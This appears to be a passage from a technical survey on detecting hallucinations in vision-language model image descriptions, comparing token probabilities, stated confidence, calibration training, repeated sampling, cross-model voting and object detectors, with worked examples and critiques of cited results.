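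The comparison is not entirely fair to token probability. The researchers gave the model the yes-or-no request and the finished claim, then read the probabilities of the claim's words. They did not use the probabilities from when the model wrote the description, so the results don't show how well those would have worked. Token probability did much better in the food test by Ferdous, where the model chose from a list of dishes and had little freedom in how to word its answer. In free descriptions, much of the variation in token probability comes from wording.

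The comparison also leaves out the log ratio, trained classifiers and the logit lens. Their published results use other measures or cover only objects, so it is unclear whether any of them would beat the probability of "Yes" on the same claims. Label errors probably lower all the numbers somewhat.

Even the best signal misjudges many claims. Its AUROC for Qwen3-VL is 0.699, which means a false claim scores higher than a true one in about three of ten comparisons. A cut-off on these scores removed 79.4% of the model's false claims, but 88.4% of the claims it removed were true. For LLaVA-1.5, 58.6% of the removed claims were true. The figure is higher for Qwen3-VL partly because a smaller share of its claims are false, which leaves more true claims for a filter to remove by mistake.

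### Errors that come from the image encoder

A model can detect some of its own mistakes, even though it uses the same image encoder to write a claim and to check it, because many mistakes arise after the encoder. In a long description, the preceding text makes some words more likely to come next, so the model may write "sink" even when little in the visual tokens supports it. A short question about the sink comes without that text, so the image has more influence on the answer. When *Exploring Causes and Mitigation* asked LLaVA-1.5 about the objects in its own descriptions, the model answered "No" for about 10% of them. The object detection programs also tended to rate the objects it rejected as less likely to be present.

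Mistakes in the visual tokens themselves are different. Every score in this section is computed from the visual tokens and some text:

score = f(V, X, C)

A can of pears and a can of peaches may produce the same visual tokens V if the print on them is too small in the photograph. The claim "the can holds pears" then gets the same score for both cans, whatever the formula f or the size of the language model. Asking the model more questions can't recover the difference, because the encoder has already lost it.

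The score can still be useful if it reflects the ambiguity. If 60% of the cans that produce these tokens hold pears, the best possible score is 0.6 for all of them, which gives the woman in the kitchen a reason to check before she serves the fruit to someone with a peach allergy. The dangerous case is a can of peaches whose visual tokens nearly always come from pears, for example because glare covers part of the label. The best possible score for the claim that the can holds pears is then close to 1, although the claim is false. A perfectly calibrated score can still be wrong in a few such cases, and no score based on the same tokens can distinguish them from the true claims.

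The findings of Lai and colleagues reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. If one part of the image suggests a bag and the rest provides evidence against it, combining the parts can correct the mistake. The hidden states of the request seem to do some of this combining, but they can only use information that the visual tokens contain.

It is uncertain how many errors come from the encoder. The editing experiment and the 10% of denied objects suggest that language expectations caused many of the hallucinations of LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, in which case a larger share of their errors would come from misread images. The lower AUROC of the "Yes" score for Qwen3-VL would fit this, but it could also mean that the newer model makes subtler claims that are harder to label. Telling the pears from the peaches requires either different visual tokens,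 for instance from a closer photograph, or evidence that doesn't depend on them, such as the barcode.

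## Asking the model how confident it is

Most app users can get a confidence score from a closed model only by asking it to write one. This stated confidence takes a few extra tokens and works with any model that follows instructions. But the model generates the number as text, in the same way that it generates the rest of its answer.

### Prompts and scales

The simplest prompt asks the model to reason step by step, then write its answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this prompt for most of its tests and compared it with two others. In top-K prompting, the model lists several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and a program takes the answer with the highest confidence. In self-reflection, the model answers first, and a second prompt asks how confident it is in that answer.

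A single confidence number for a whole description is ambiguous. If the woman in the kitchen asks "How sure are you?" and hears "80%", the answer could mean that about 80% of the claims are true or that the description has an 80% chance of containing no errors. She also can't tell from the number whether to doubt the kettle or the pears. Asking about each claim separately avoids both problems but takes one request per claim.

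Researchers compute ECE and AUROC from the written numbers as from any other score. Models often write the same few numbers, which produces many ties. If token probabilities are available, one can compute a finer score from the probability P(c) of each number on a scale from 0 to 10:

expected confidence = Σ (c ÷ 10) × P(c)

If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the expected confidence is 0.83, but a user who has only the text sees only the 9.

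### Calibration across models and tasks

Xuan and colleagues compared three categories of model. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1, are trained mainly to follow requests. Text-reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, are further trained to write out intermediate steps. Visual reasoning models, here OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, can also work with the image during those steps. The questions covered four domains: images from many academic subjects, videos, facts about pictured things, and mathematics with diagrams. The table gives accuracy and ECE for five of the ten models in the main results.

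| Model | Category | Academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | Mathematics (MathVista) | Mathematics (MathVision) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | Visual reasoning | 73.7% / 0.047 | 50.0% / 0.242 | 56.0% / 0.111 |
| o4-mini | Visual reasoning | 68.7% / 0.174 | 48.5% / 0.388 | 52.4% / 0.327 |
| o1 | Text reasoning | 70.4% / 0.245 | 46.7% / 0.474 | 51.0% / 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0% / 0.321 | 47.9% / 0.485 | 43.0% / 0.535 |
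| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8% / 0.392 | 49.9% / 0.466 | 40.8% / 0.580 |

o3 had the lowest ECE on every test except the factual questions, where o4-mini had 0.069 and o3 had 0.085.

The table can also be used to estimate roughly how confident the models were. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For GPT-4.1, this sum is 96% to 97% in all three columns, although its accuracy ranged from 43% to 65%, so its stated confidence apparently hardly changed with the difficulty of the questions. The gap between average confidence and accuracy never exceeds ECE, so o3's average confidence can't have been more than 78% on the academic questions or 67% on MathVision.

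The same arithmetic casts doubt on the benefit of text reasoning. On the academic questions, the reasoning version of Kimi-VL had an ECE of 0.433, compared with 0.492 for the instruction-tuned version. But it was also 6.5 points more accurate, and the implied average confidence of both versions is about 88%, so the higher accuracy seems to account for the lower ECE.

Accuracy doesn't explain why o3 had the lowest ECE on MathVista. All ten models answered 43% to 50% of the questions correctly, but the nine besides o3 had ECEs between 0.388 and 0.485. The cause is unclear because, as Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, the only two visual reasoning models they could test are closed and come from one developer. The advantage could therefore come from some part of OpenAI's training other than visual reasoning. Their main tables also don't report AUROC, so they don't show how well o3's confidence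 separates right answers from wrong ones.

Two other scenarios varied the form of the input. In one, the question was part of the image, and accuracy and calibration got worse even for o3 and o4-mini. The other presented the same problem either as a picture or as text, for example a function as a graph or as a formula. On the mathematical problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with pictures. Most models made more mistakes with pictures and did not lower their confidence to match. The exception was o3, which had an ECE of 0.037 with pictures and 0.081 with text over all the problems in this scenario.

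Xuan and colleagues also propose a prompt that asks the model to describe the image and state its confidence in the description, then to answer the question with a confidence that takes the first one into account. This prompt reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B on the picture problems from 0.431 to 0.365, compared with 0.402 for self-reflection and 0.447 for top-K prompting. Accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which could account for half of the reduction in ECE. The model remained badly overconfident even with this prompt.

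### Confidence when the image gets worse

A useful confidence score should fall when the image gets worse, but the scores from the small model that named dishes barely fell when the photographs were darkened. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch with a score based on token probabilities in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*. As they added more noise to the part of each image that held the key evidence, accuracy fell sharply but confidence barely changed.

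At each position in the response, their score takes the k most probable tokens, averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities, and then averages over all T positions:

C = (1/T) Σₜ [ −(1/k) Σᵢ log pᵢ ]

With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.001 give 3.46. A higher value therefore means more certainty, although the paper's text says the opposite. The average may be so stable partly because it covers the whole response, including many words that are easy to predict without the image.

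Du and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of original and noisy images. One part of the reward grows with the difference in the model's confidence between the two images. Another part adds the model's confidence on the original image if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. The table shows how much four kinds of damage changed the score on MathVision.

| Damage to the image | Change before training | Change after training |
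| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 |
| Covered areas | −0.24 | −1.13 |
| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 |

The trained model responds much more to damage, but its ECE on undamaged images only fell from 0.646 to 0.622. The first part of the reward doesn't depend on whether the damage made the answer less reliable. If a slightly noisy photograph still clearly shows the word "pears", confidence should stay high, but this part of the reward is higher when confidence drops.

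### Noise on the object in question

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, used noise to train stated confidence directly. They built their training examples from an existing collection of images, questions and answers:

1. A small language model picks out the object that the question is about, such as a steak on a plate.
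2. Two vision programs, GroundingDINO and Segment Anything, locate the object and trace its outline.
3. The researchers sample a target confidence c between 0% and 100% and add random noise inside the outline, in more rounds if the target is lower: rounds = maximum × (1 − c/100). The plate and the background stay clear.
4. They ask how certain one can be about "the model's answer", with c as the correct reply. They chose the third person because asking a model about its own answer often produced inflated numbers.

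In training, the model first learns to write the target confidence c for each noisy image. Preference optimisation then trains it to prefer c to 100% − c, so for a target of 90% the rejected reply is 10%. At a target of 50%, the two replies are the same, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

The larger problem is that the targets measure noise instead of how often the answer is right. If people and models can still recognise a steak in nearly every image with half the maximum noise, the right confidence is close to 100%, but training teaches the model to write 50%. The method can teach a model to be less sure when an object is hard to see, but it doesn't tie the model's stated confidence to its error rate.

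Each model stated a confidence for every candidate answer, and the answer it gave the highest confidence counted as its choice. The table shows the results on the adversarial variant of POPE.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2-VL | 4% | 72% | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| InternVL2 | 66% | 78% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
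| Phi-3.5-vision | 28% | 64% | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on these yes-or-no questions, so Qwen2-VL's 4% probably means that it often gave "yes" and "no" the same confidence or wrote no usable number. Much of its gain may come from learning to answer this unusual kind of request. InternVL2 could already answer such requests, so it is the fairer test, and it improved moderately.

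After training, the two Qwen models still gave poor confidence estimates. On questions about attributes such as colour, Qwen-VL's Brier score improved from 0.473 to 0.278, but always stating 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. The location of the noise mattered, since spreading it over the whole image didn't improve Qwen2-VL's calibration. The same training on images without noise didn't improve it either. Zhao and colleagues also found that stated confidence agreed better with the model's token probabilities after training. For Qwen2-VL on the same POPE questions, the rank correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.37.

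### Separate scores for vision and reasoning

A model can also misjudge an image that it has read correctly, for example by making an arithmetic error with the right numbers. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, therefore have the model write its visual observations and its reasoning as separate passages, and state a confidence from 0 to 10 for each. After dividing both by 10, a program combines the visual confidence v and the reasoning confidence r with the harmonic mean:

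overall confidence = 2 × v × r ÷ (v + r)

With v = 0.2 and r = 1, this gives 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.6, so a doubtful reading of the image keeps the score low even when the reasoning is good.

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the main reward is

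reward = correct − 2 × (overall confidence − correct)² − 0.4 × (v − S)²

The second term is a Brier penalty on the overall confidence. The third term needs a target S for the visual confidence, but nobody has labelled whether the visual passages are correct. Xiao and colleagues estimate S from the model's own probabilities:

1. They hide 80% of the image at random and compute how much the probabilities of the tokens in the visual passage change, measured by KL divergence. A large change means that the passage depends on the image.
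2. They compute the average entropy of the token probabilities with the full image, −Σ p log p. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when several compete, as with "pears" and "peaches".
3. They take log(KL divergence) − log(entropy), compare the result with those of the other responses in the same training batch, and convert it to a value between 0 and 1.

For example, a KL divergence of 2 and an entropy of 0.5 give 1.39 before the final conversion. Reducing only the KL divergence, to 0.2, gives −0.92, so the target for visual confidence is lower.

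S has the same weakness as the log ratio with and without the image, because a passage based on a confidently misread label also has a high KL divergence and low entropy. S is also relative to the batch, so an average passage gets a target of about 0.5 whether most passages in the batch are right or wrong. S can therefore rank passages, but it isn't a probability of being correct. Xiao and colleagues checked the ranking on 1,500 captions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had judged, and found an AUROC of 0.746.

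They trained versions of Qwen3-VL with four and eight billion parameters (4B and 8B) on 12,000 questions. The thirteen test benchmarks mostly cover mathematics, diagrams and school or university subjects. The table gives averages. "Best earlier method" is the strongest existing method they retrained for comparison.

| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, original | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
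| 4B, best earlier method | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| 8B, original | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| 8B, best earlier method | 73.1% | 0.171 | 0.670 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

The figures for the original models are doubtful. On one set of geometry questions, the original 4B model has an accuracy of 51.4% and an ECE of 0.773, but a model that always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.486. An ECE of 0.773 would require high confidence mostly on wrong answers and low confidence mostly on right ones, and the AUROC of 0.504 for the same questions rules that out. The paper's text also gives the 8B model's starting ECE as 0.204, but the tables give 0.401. The comparison with the best earlier method is more reliable and still shows a clear improvement in both calibration and discrimination.

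Most of this improvement comes from the target for visual confidence. Asking for two scores without training the visual one left the 4B model's ECE at 0.164, about the same as with the best earlier method. Adding S reduced it to 0.121. Slightly increasing the penalty on the least certain words of the visual passage when a response does badly reduced it further, to 0.098. The gains were uneven across benchmarks. The 4B model's ECE was 0.017 on everyday photographs with common-sense questions but 0.335 on MMMU-Pro.

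For descriptions, the visual confidence covers the whole passage, so a reader still can't tell from it which object to doubt.

### Whether confidence depends on what the model wrote

A reader may take a confidence score of "9 out of 10" to mean that the model checked its own text and found little wrong. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, a September 2026 study, tests whether the score reflects such a check, using three experiments on Qwen3-VL before and after VL-Calibration training.

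The first experiment replaces one part of a response and measures how much the model's probabilities for the confidence scores from 0 to 10 change. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without overlap. The researchers count confidence as nearly unchanged if the divergence is at most 0.1. This threshold is fairly strict, since a model that changes from 0.8 for "9" and 0.2 for "8" to the reverse already has a divergence of 0.28. The table shows how often the 4B model's confidence was nearly unchanged on four mathematics benchmarks.

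| Part replaced | Before calibration training | After calibration training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual passage | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because another model wrote the replacement passages under instructions to stay consistent with the image and keep the same answer. Confidence shouldn't change when one accurate description replaces another. The comparison between the columns is also uneven, because the trained model has two scores and the researchers average the changes in both. If only the visual score responds to a new visual passage, averaging halves the measured change. The rise was also much smaller in the 8B model, from 64–73% to 70–79%. The last row is stronger evidence, because a different answer should usually get a different confidence unless both are equally likely to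 be wrong.

In the second experiment, the researchers hid some or all of the response from the model when it stated its confidence. Average confidence fell modestly as the hidden share rose from 0% to 75%, then went up again when the whole response was hidden. The researchers conclude that the models make little use of the response. However, a response with random gaps may look worse than no response, and the model can still estimate how difficult a question is from the question and the image.

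In the third experiment, the researchers looked for hesitation such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the original 4B model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. They cut each of these responses just before the hesitation and again after the sentence that followed, and each time asked the model how confident it was in the same final answer. Confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it didn't generally fall. Some rechecks confirm an answer, so confidence shouldn't always fall. By this measure, the trained model's confidence changed more often than the original's, which goes against the paper's argument that calibration training makes the problem worse.

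### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

The same study bases a Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS) on two of these experiments ("trajectory" means the written response). TGS-self is the average expected confidence with the response visible minus the average with it hidden. TGS-pair is the average confidence after a correct response minus the average after a copy with one error, such as a false colour or number in the visual passage, a mistake in the reasoning, or a wrong answer. Both can range from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks.

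| Model | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, original | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| 8B, original | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | −0.018 | 0.065 |

TGS-self is hard to interpret because increases and decreases in confidence can cancel out. If a model raised its confidence by 0.2 after reading good reasoning and lowered it by 0.2 after reading bad reasoning, it would be using the text well, but its TGS-self would be 0 if half of its reasoning were bad. A negative value may mean only that the text more often justifies lowering confidence than raising it. The value of −0.012 is also not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.32).

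TGS-pair is the better test, because an error should lower confidence. Errors lowered these models' confidence by only 5 to 8 percentage points on average, and errors in the visual passage had the smallest effect. But some of the errors are hard to spot. When the researchers showed pairs of visual passages to another vision-language model, it picked out the one with the error 75.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even an attentive reader of these responses might not get a TGS-pair close to 1.

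For image descriptions, this result matters more than the other two because the visual passage is a description. If the stated confidence barely drops when the passage contains a false colour, the number can't be used to check the details.

### Low error without checking the answer

A model can have a low ECE without checking its answers if it learns which kinds of question it usually gets right. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about which objects are in a kitchen and gets 45 right, then answers 50 about what a label says and gets 25 right. It always states a confidence of 0.9 for the first kind and 0.5 for the second. Its ECE is 0, as with the constant score discussed earlier, but its AUROC is better than guessing. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of right and wrong answers. The right answer has the higher score in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, and 850 are ties, which count as half. AUROC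 is therefore (1,125 + 425) ÷ 2,100 = 0.74.

This AUROC is close to the 0.76 of the models trained with VL-Calibration, so even a value that high doesn't prove that a model evaluates individual answers. To test whether it does, one can compute AUROC separately for each kind of question, which gives 0.5 in the example. The trained models reach 0.69 to 0.84 within single benchmarks, so they do more than recognise the benchmark. But each benchmark also contains easy and hard types of question, and the models may only be telling those apart.

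Such a score is still useful. The woman in the kitchen could use it to decide to trust the model's description of the kettle and check the can, which would usually be sensible. It wouldn't help her choose between two cans, one with a clear label and one with glare across it.

A model's stated confidence can also depend on the individual image without depending on the written reasoning. The model can use the visual tokens directly when it states its confidence, and it may not have reached its answer through the written steps. When the image was removed, the trained 4B model's average confidence on one benchmark fell from 0.83 to 0.22, so it depends on the image to some extent. The evidence in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. In these models, stated confidence is a poor check on the text, although it predicts right answers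 better than before.

The finding also may not apply to other models. Apart from Qwen3-VL, the researchers tested only InternVL3.5-8B, which had a TGS-pair of 0.069 and whose language model also comes from the Qwen family. They didn't test o3, the best-calibrated model in Xuan and colleagues' comparison, or any other large closed model. In addition, most of the ten benchmarks are about mathematics, where a model has many more chances to make a mistake after reading the image than it does when describing a kitchen.

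Two smaller tests come closer to ordinary descriptions. GQA has questions about everyday photographs, and MM-Vet tests a mix of recognition, reading and general knowledge. The table shows the effect of VL-Calibration training on each.

| Model and benchmark | ECE | AUROC | TGS-pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, GQA | 0.200 → 0.223 | 0.624 → 0.614 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| 4B, MM-Vet | 0.317 → 0.352 | 0.695 → 0.707 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
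| 8B, GQA | 0.338 → 0.246 | 0.610 → 0.600 | 0.14 → 0.01 |
| 8B, MM-Vet | 0.405 → 0.344 | 0.629 → 0.627 | 0.05 → 0.01 |

Calibration got worse in the 4B model and better in the 8B model. AUROC hardly changed in either, so the large gain in discrimination on the thirteen benchmarks didn't carry over to these questions. After training, the confidence of both models responded even less to errors in the text. Someone who plans to rely on stated confidence for photographs of kitchens and medicine labels therefore has to test it on such photographs, whatever the model's results on mathematics.

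## Checking a claim with repeated answers, other models and separate detectors

A user who has only an image and a model's description of it can test the description's claims without relying on the model's stated confidence. They can ask the same model again, ask a different model, or run a program built for checking. A check is less likely to repeat the original model's mistakes if it has less in common with that model.

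### Asking the same model again

When a model picks its words at random, it can give a different answer each time. If the answers vary a lot, the model is probably unsure. Suppose someone asks ten times what is in the can and gets "pears" four times, "canned pears" once, "they are pears" once, "peaches" three times and "fruit" once. Only 40% of the answers are exactly "pears", but 60% mean pears. A program therefore groups the answers by meaning before it counts them. It usually puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Fruit" stays separate because a fruit need not be a pear.

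With sₖ for the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ sₖ log sₖ

If sampled answers are grouped by meaning and the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 with natural logarithms. It is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning. *HEDGE* (2025) computes this entropy for vision-language models, along with a simpler measure called RadFlag, the share of sampled answers that differ in meaning from the model's standard answer. If the standard answer is "pears" and 60% of the sampled answers agree with it, RadFlag is 0.4. *HEDGE* weights the groups by token probabilities, but plain counts also work when an app returns only text.

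Whole descriptions are harder to compare, because two accurate descriptions can mention different things. As with stated confidence, one score for the whole text doesn't show how reliable the hedged or unhedged claims about the kettle and the pears are individually, a problem that *SpanUQ* (2026) points out for text models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), also on text, instead tests one claim at a time. It samples 25 new responses, uses a program to classify each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and computes the entropy of the shares in those three categories.

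This entropy can mislead. It is 0 if all 25 responses contradict the claim, the same as if they all support it. It is 0.67 if 10 new descriptions of the kitchen mention that a burner is on and the other 15 don't mention the burners, although none contradicts the claim. A safer method is to count how many descriptions support the claim and how many contradict it, and to ask about the claim directly when most do neither.

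Taking more samples doesn't correct a consistent mistake. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, as samples are added, the accuracy of a vote among one model's answers approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. If the model answers "pears" 60% of the time for a particular can of peaches, the winning answer among a thousand samples will almost certainly be "pears".

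### TACO

Liu and colleagues reword the question instead of repeating it. Their system, TACO, has four stages:

1. A text-only language model turns the description's claims into yes-or-no questions.
2. It rewords each question several times, for example "Does the can hold pears?" and "Are there pears in the can?"
3. The vision-language model answers every version, and a program combines the answers into one answer with a confidence score.
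4. The text-only model rewrites the description to match these answers, without access to the image.

They chose to reword the questions because sampling produced too little variation in yes-or-no answers. The questions have to be positive, because both models tested often gave inconsistent answers to questions like "Are there no balls in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly.

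TACO has two ways of computing confidence from n answers. Self-consistency needs only the text, while self-confidence also uses the probability p that the model gave each answer:

self-consistency = (number of answers that match the majority) ÷ n

self-confidence = (1/n) × Σ p, summed over the answers that match the majority

Suppose the model answers "Yes" to three wordings with a probability of 0.55 each, and "No" to two with a probability of 0.95 each. The majority answer is "Yes", with a self-consistency of 0.6 and a self-confidence of 0.33. The same self-confidence calculation for "No" gives 0.38, so the minority answer can score higher. Neither score is a calibrated probability. If all five answers were "Yes" with a probability of 0.6 each, self-consistency would be 1 and self-confidence 0.6.

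Liu and colleagues tested TACO with LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM2 on five benchmarks. The table compares each model's ordinary answers with those from TACO, which used self-confidence and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its text-only model.

| Benchmark and measure | LLaVA-1.5 | CogVLM2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| POPE, adversarial variant, accuracy | 79.6% → 84.8% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| POPE, random variant, accuracy | 83.5% → 89.3% | 88.5% → 86.4% |
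| HallusionBench, accuracy | 49.6% → 55.6% | 53.1% → 59.3% |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 49.5% → 28.8% | 50.9% → 37.1% |
| AMBER, objects covered | 51.1% → 49.0% | 61.9% → 59.0% |
| MM-Hal, answers with a hallucination | 69% → 52% | 53% → 51% |

They also report fewer hallucinations for both models on MME, which tests perception with yes-or-no questions. The AMBER result is the most relevant here because it concerns free-form descriptions. The MM-Hal result in the last row is weak evidence for CogVLM2, since that benchmark has only 96 questions.

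On POPE, TACO lowered CogVLM2's accuracy on the random variant and did worse on all three variants than visual contrastive decoding, a method that compares the model's probabilities with those for a distorted image. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that TACO consistently outperforms both direct prompting and contrastive decoding. On HallusionBench, TACO overcorrected CogVLM2's tendency to answer "yes", taking it from 17 percentage points too many "yes" answers to 8 too few. This matters because a checker that answers "no" too often deletes true claims.

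In most of these tests, self-confidence beat self-consistency by less than one point, so a user without token probabilities loses little. It is less clear how useful either number is as a confidence score, because the results tables give neither ECE nor AUROC, though answers did vary significantly more on questions the models got wrong. TACO also uses the same image encoder for every wording, so if the encoder misreads the label on the can, all five answers may be wrong.

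### Asking other models

A different model may have a different image encoder and different training data. If three models each judge 80% of yes-or-no claims correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of claims and all three wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. So when all three agree, they are right 0.512 ÷ 0.520 = 98.5% of the time.

Now suppose all three make the same error on 10% of claims and err independently on the rest. To be right on 80% overall, each must be right on 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 88.9% of the remaining claims. All three are then right on 0.9 × 0.889³ = 63.2% of all claims and all three are wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 10.1%. They therefore agree on 73.3% of claims and are right on 0.632 ÷ 0.733 = 86% of those.

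| | Independent errors | Shared error on 10% of claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three models agree | 52% of claims | 73% of claims |
| Unanimous answer is right | 98.5% | 86% |
| Majority is right in a two-to-one vote | 80% | 89% |

The models with shared errors agree more often, so someone without labelled claims might think they are the more reliable set. Their split votes are more reliable than their unanimous ones, because every shared error produces a unanimous vote.

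Real models' accuracy may be more correlated than in the worked example with shared errors, where the correlation is 0.44. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families, such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, on three sets of short questions about images. On VQAv2, the correlation between two models' per-question accuracy averaged 0.53 for models from different families and 0.67 for models from the same family. The corresponding averages were 0.46 and 0.59 on TextVQA, which requires reading text, and 0.58 and 0.73 on GQA.

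These correlations may overstate the problem. If a reference answer is wrong, all the models that answered correctly are marked wrong together. Two models can also make different mistakes on an open question, and comparing their answers would reveal this. On a yes-or-no claim, however, two wrong answers are always the same.

With n models and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent models that would be equally informative is roughly

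effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For 17 models and a correlation of 0.53, this gives 1.8, and adding more models cannot raise it above 1/0.53 = 1.9. Bugaud's estimate uses the whole table of correlations and is higher, at 2.5 to 3.6 depending on the question set. Voting therefore helped little. On VQAv2, the best single model got 86.29% and a majority vote of all 17 got 86.25%. The vote lost half a point on GQA but gained 2.8 points on TextVQA, where the correlations were lowest.

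Voting fails when several weaker models share an error and outvote a better one, as *Diversity Matters* (2026) also describes. In Bugaud's data, the majority was wrong and the best model right on 2.5% of VQAv2 questions and 6.5% of GQA questions. Five of the 17 models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family. A weighted vote with only the best model from each family reached 86.63% on VQAv2, nearly the same as the 86.70% with all 17. It is therefore better to check a model's answer with one from a different family.

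Even that doesn't make the errors independent. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much six models' answer probabilities changed. The models tended to be insensitive to the blurring on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. On six questions that Zhang shows, LLaVA-1.5 and two Qwen models all gave wrong answers with probabilities above 0.99. Neither token probabilities nor a vote among the three models would have caught these errors, but the examples were selected, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

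Newer models may still make the same errors as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that text models' errors were more correlated when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. If vision-language models follow the same pattern, agreement between two good models will be weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Developers should therefore use labelled claims to measure how often unanimous answers are right, instead of calculating it from each model's accuracy. When the models disagree, an app can withhold the claim or tell the user.

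### Image-text similarity and object detectors

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. To check a claim, a program computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

score(C) = cos(numbers for the image, numbers for the claim)

Checking claims with CLIP takes very little compute, since the image is encoded only once for all of them. But CLIP summarises the whole image in a single list of numbers, which small details affect little. It may also give similar scores to claims with similar wording, such as "two mugs" and "three mugs", or "the kettle is left of the mugs" and "the mugs are left of the kettle". In the comparison by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, CLIP's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.66, so it should not be the only check on a detailed description.

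An object detector takes an image and the name of an object and returns a box around each match it finds, with a confidence score for each box. *DASH* (2025) uses the highest of these scores as the probability that the object is in the image. A manual check of the results found that the detector, OWLv2, had missed clearly visible pots and faucets and had not counted vans or trucks as cars. Most of its errors came from a few kinds of object, so a system that used it to check descriptions of kitchens could repeatedly delete true claims about pots.

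Grounding DINO, another common detector, tends to make the opposite mistake. According to *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), it works well when the object is known to be in the image but otherwise often detects things that aren't there. The researchers switched to OWLv2 for this reason and accepted more missed objects. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) gave Grounding DINO phrases such as "blue mask" and "pink stain" for images that contained no such thing, and the detector still returned many boxes, most of them large. This is a serious weakness in a detector used to check whether the kettle is there, and a box that covers most of the photograph is weak evidence that it is.

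*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO on street scenes with artificially inserted objects. Whether the detector found an object depended on the object's position, and the positions where it failed changed with the wording of the prompt.

Requiring two detectors to agree seems to help. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) used detectors to label objects in training data for LLaVA-1.5. Before training, 52.7% of the model's responses included a false object. That share fell to 14.3% after training with labels from Grounding DINO, and to 6.6% when the researchers cross-checked those labels with a second detector, YOLO World. The evidence is indirect because these are error rates for the trained model, not the detectors.

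For the kitchen description, a detector can look for the kettle, the mugs, the can and the burner. It can count the mugs if they don't hide each other, and its boxes show roughly what is next to what. It can't read the label on the can, and an ordinary detector can't reliably detect whether a burner is on.

### Detectors trained to mark errors

Some programs learn from labelled examples to mark the false words in a text, and the SHROOM-Visions competition compared such programs in 2026. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 623 submissions from 27 teams. Each system received an image, a request and a response, and had to estimate the probability that each character in the response belonged to an error. It also had to name the type of error: invention, mischaracterisation, misread text, miscounting or other. For example, *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026)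 explains that if an image shows exactly three apples, "There are five apples and a banana" contains a miscount ("five") and an invention ("a banana").

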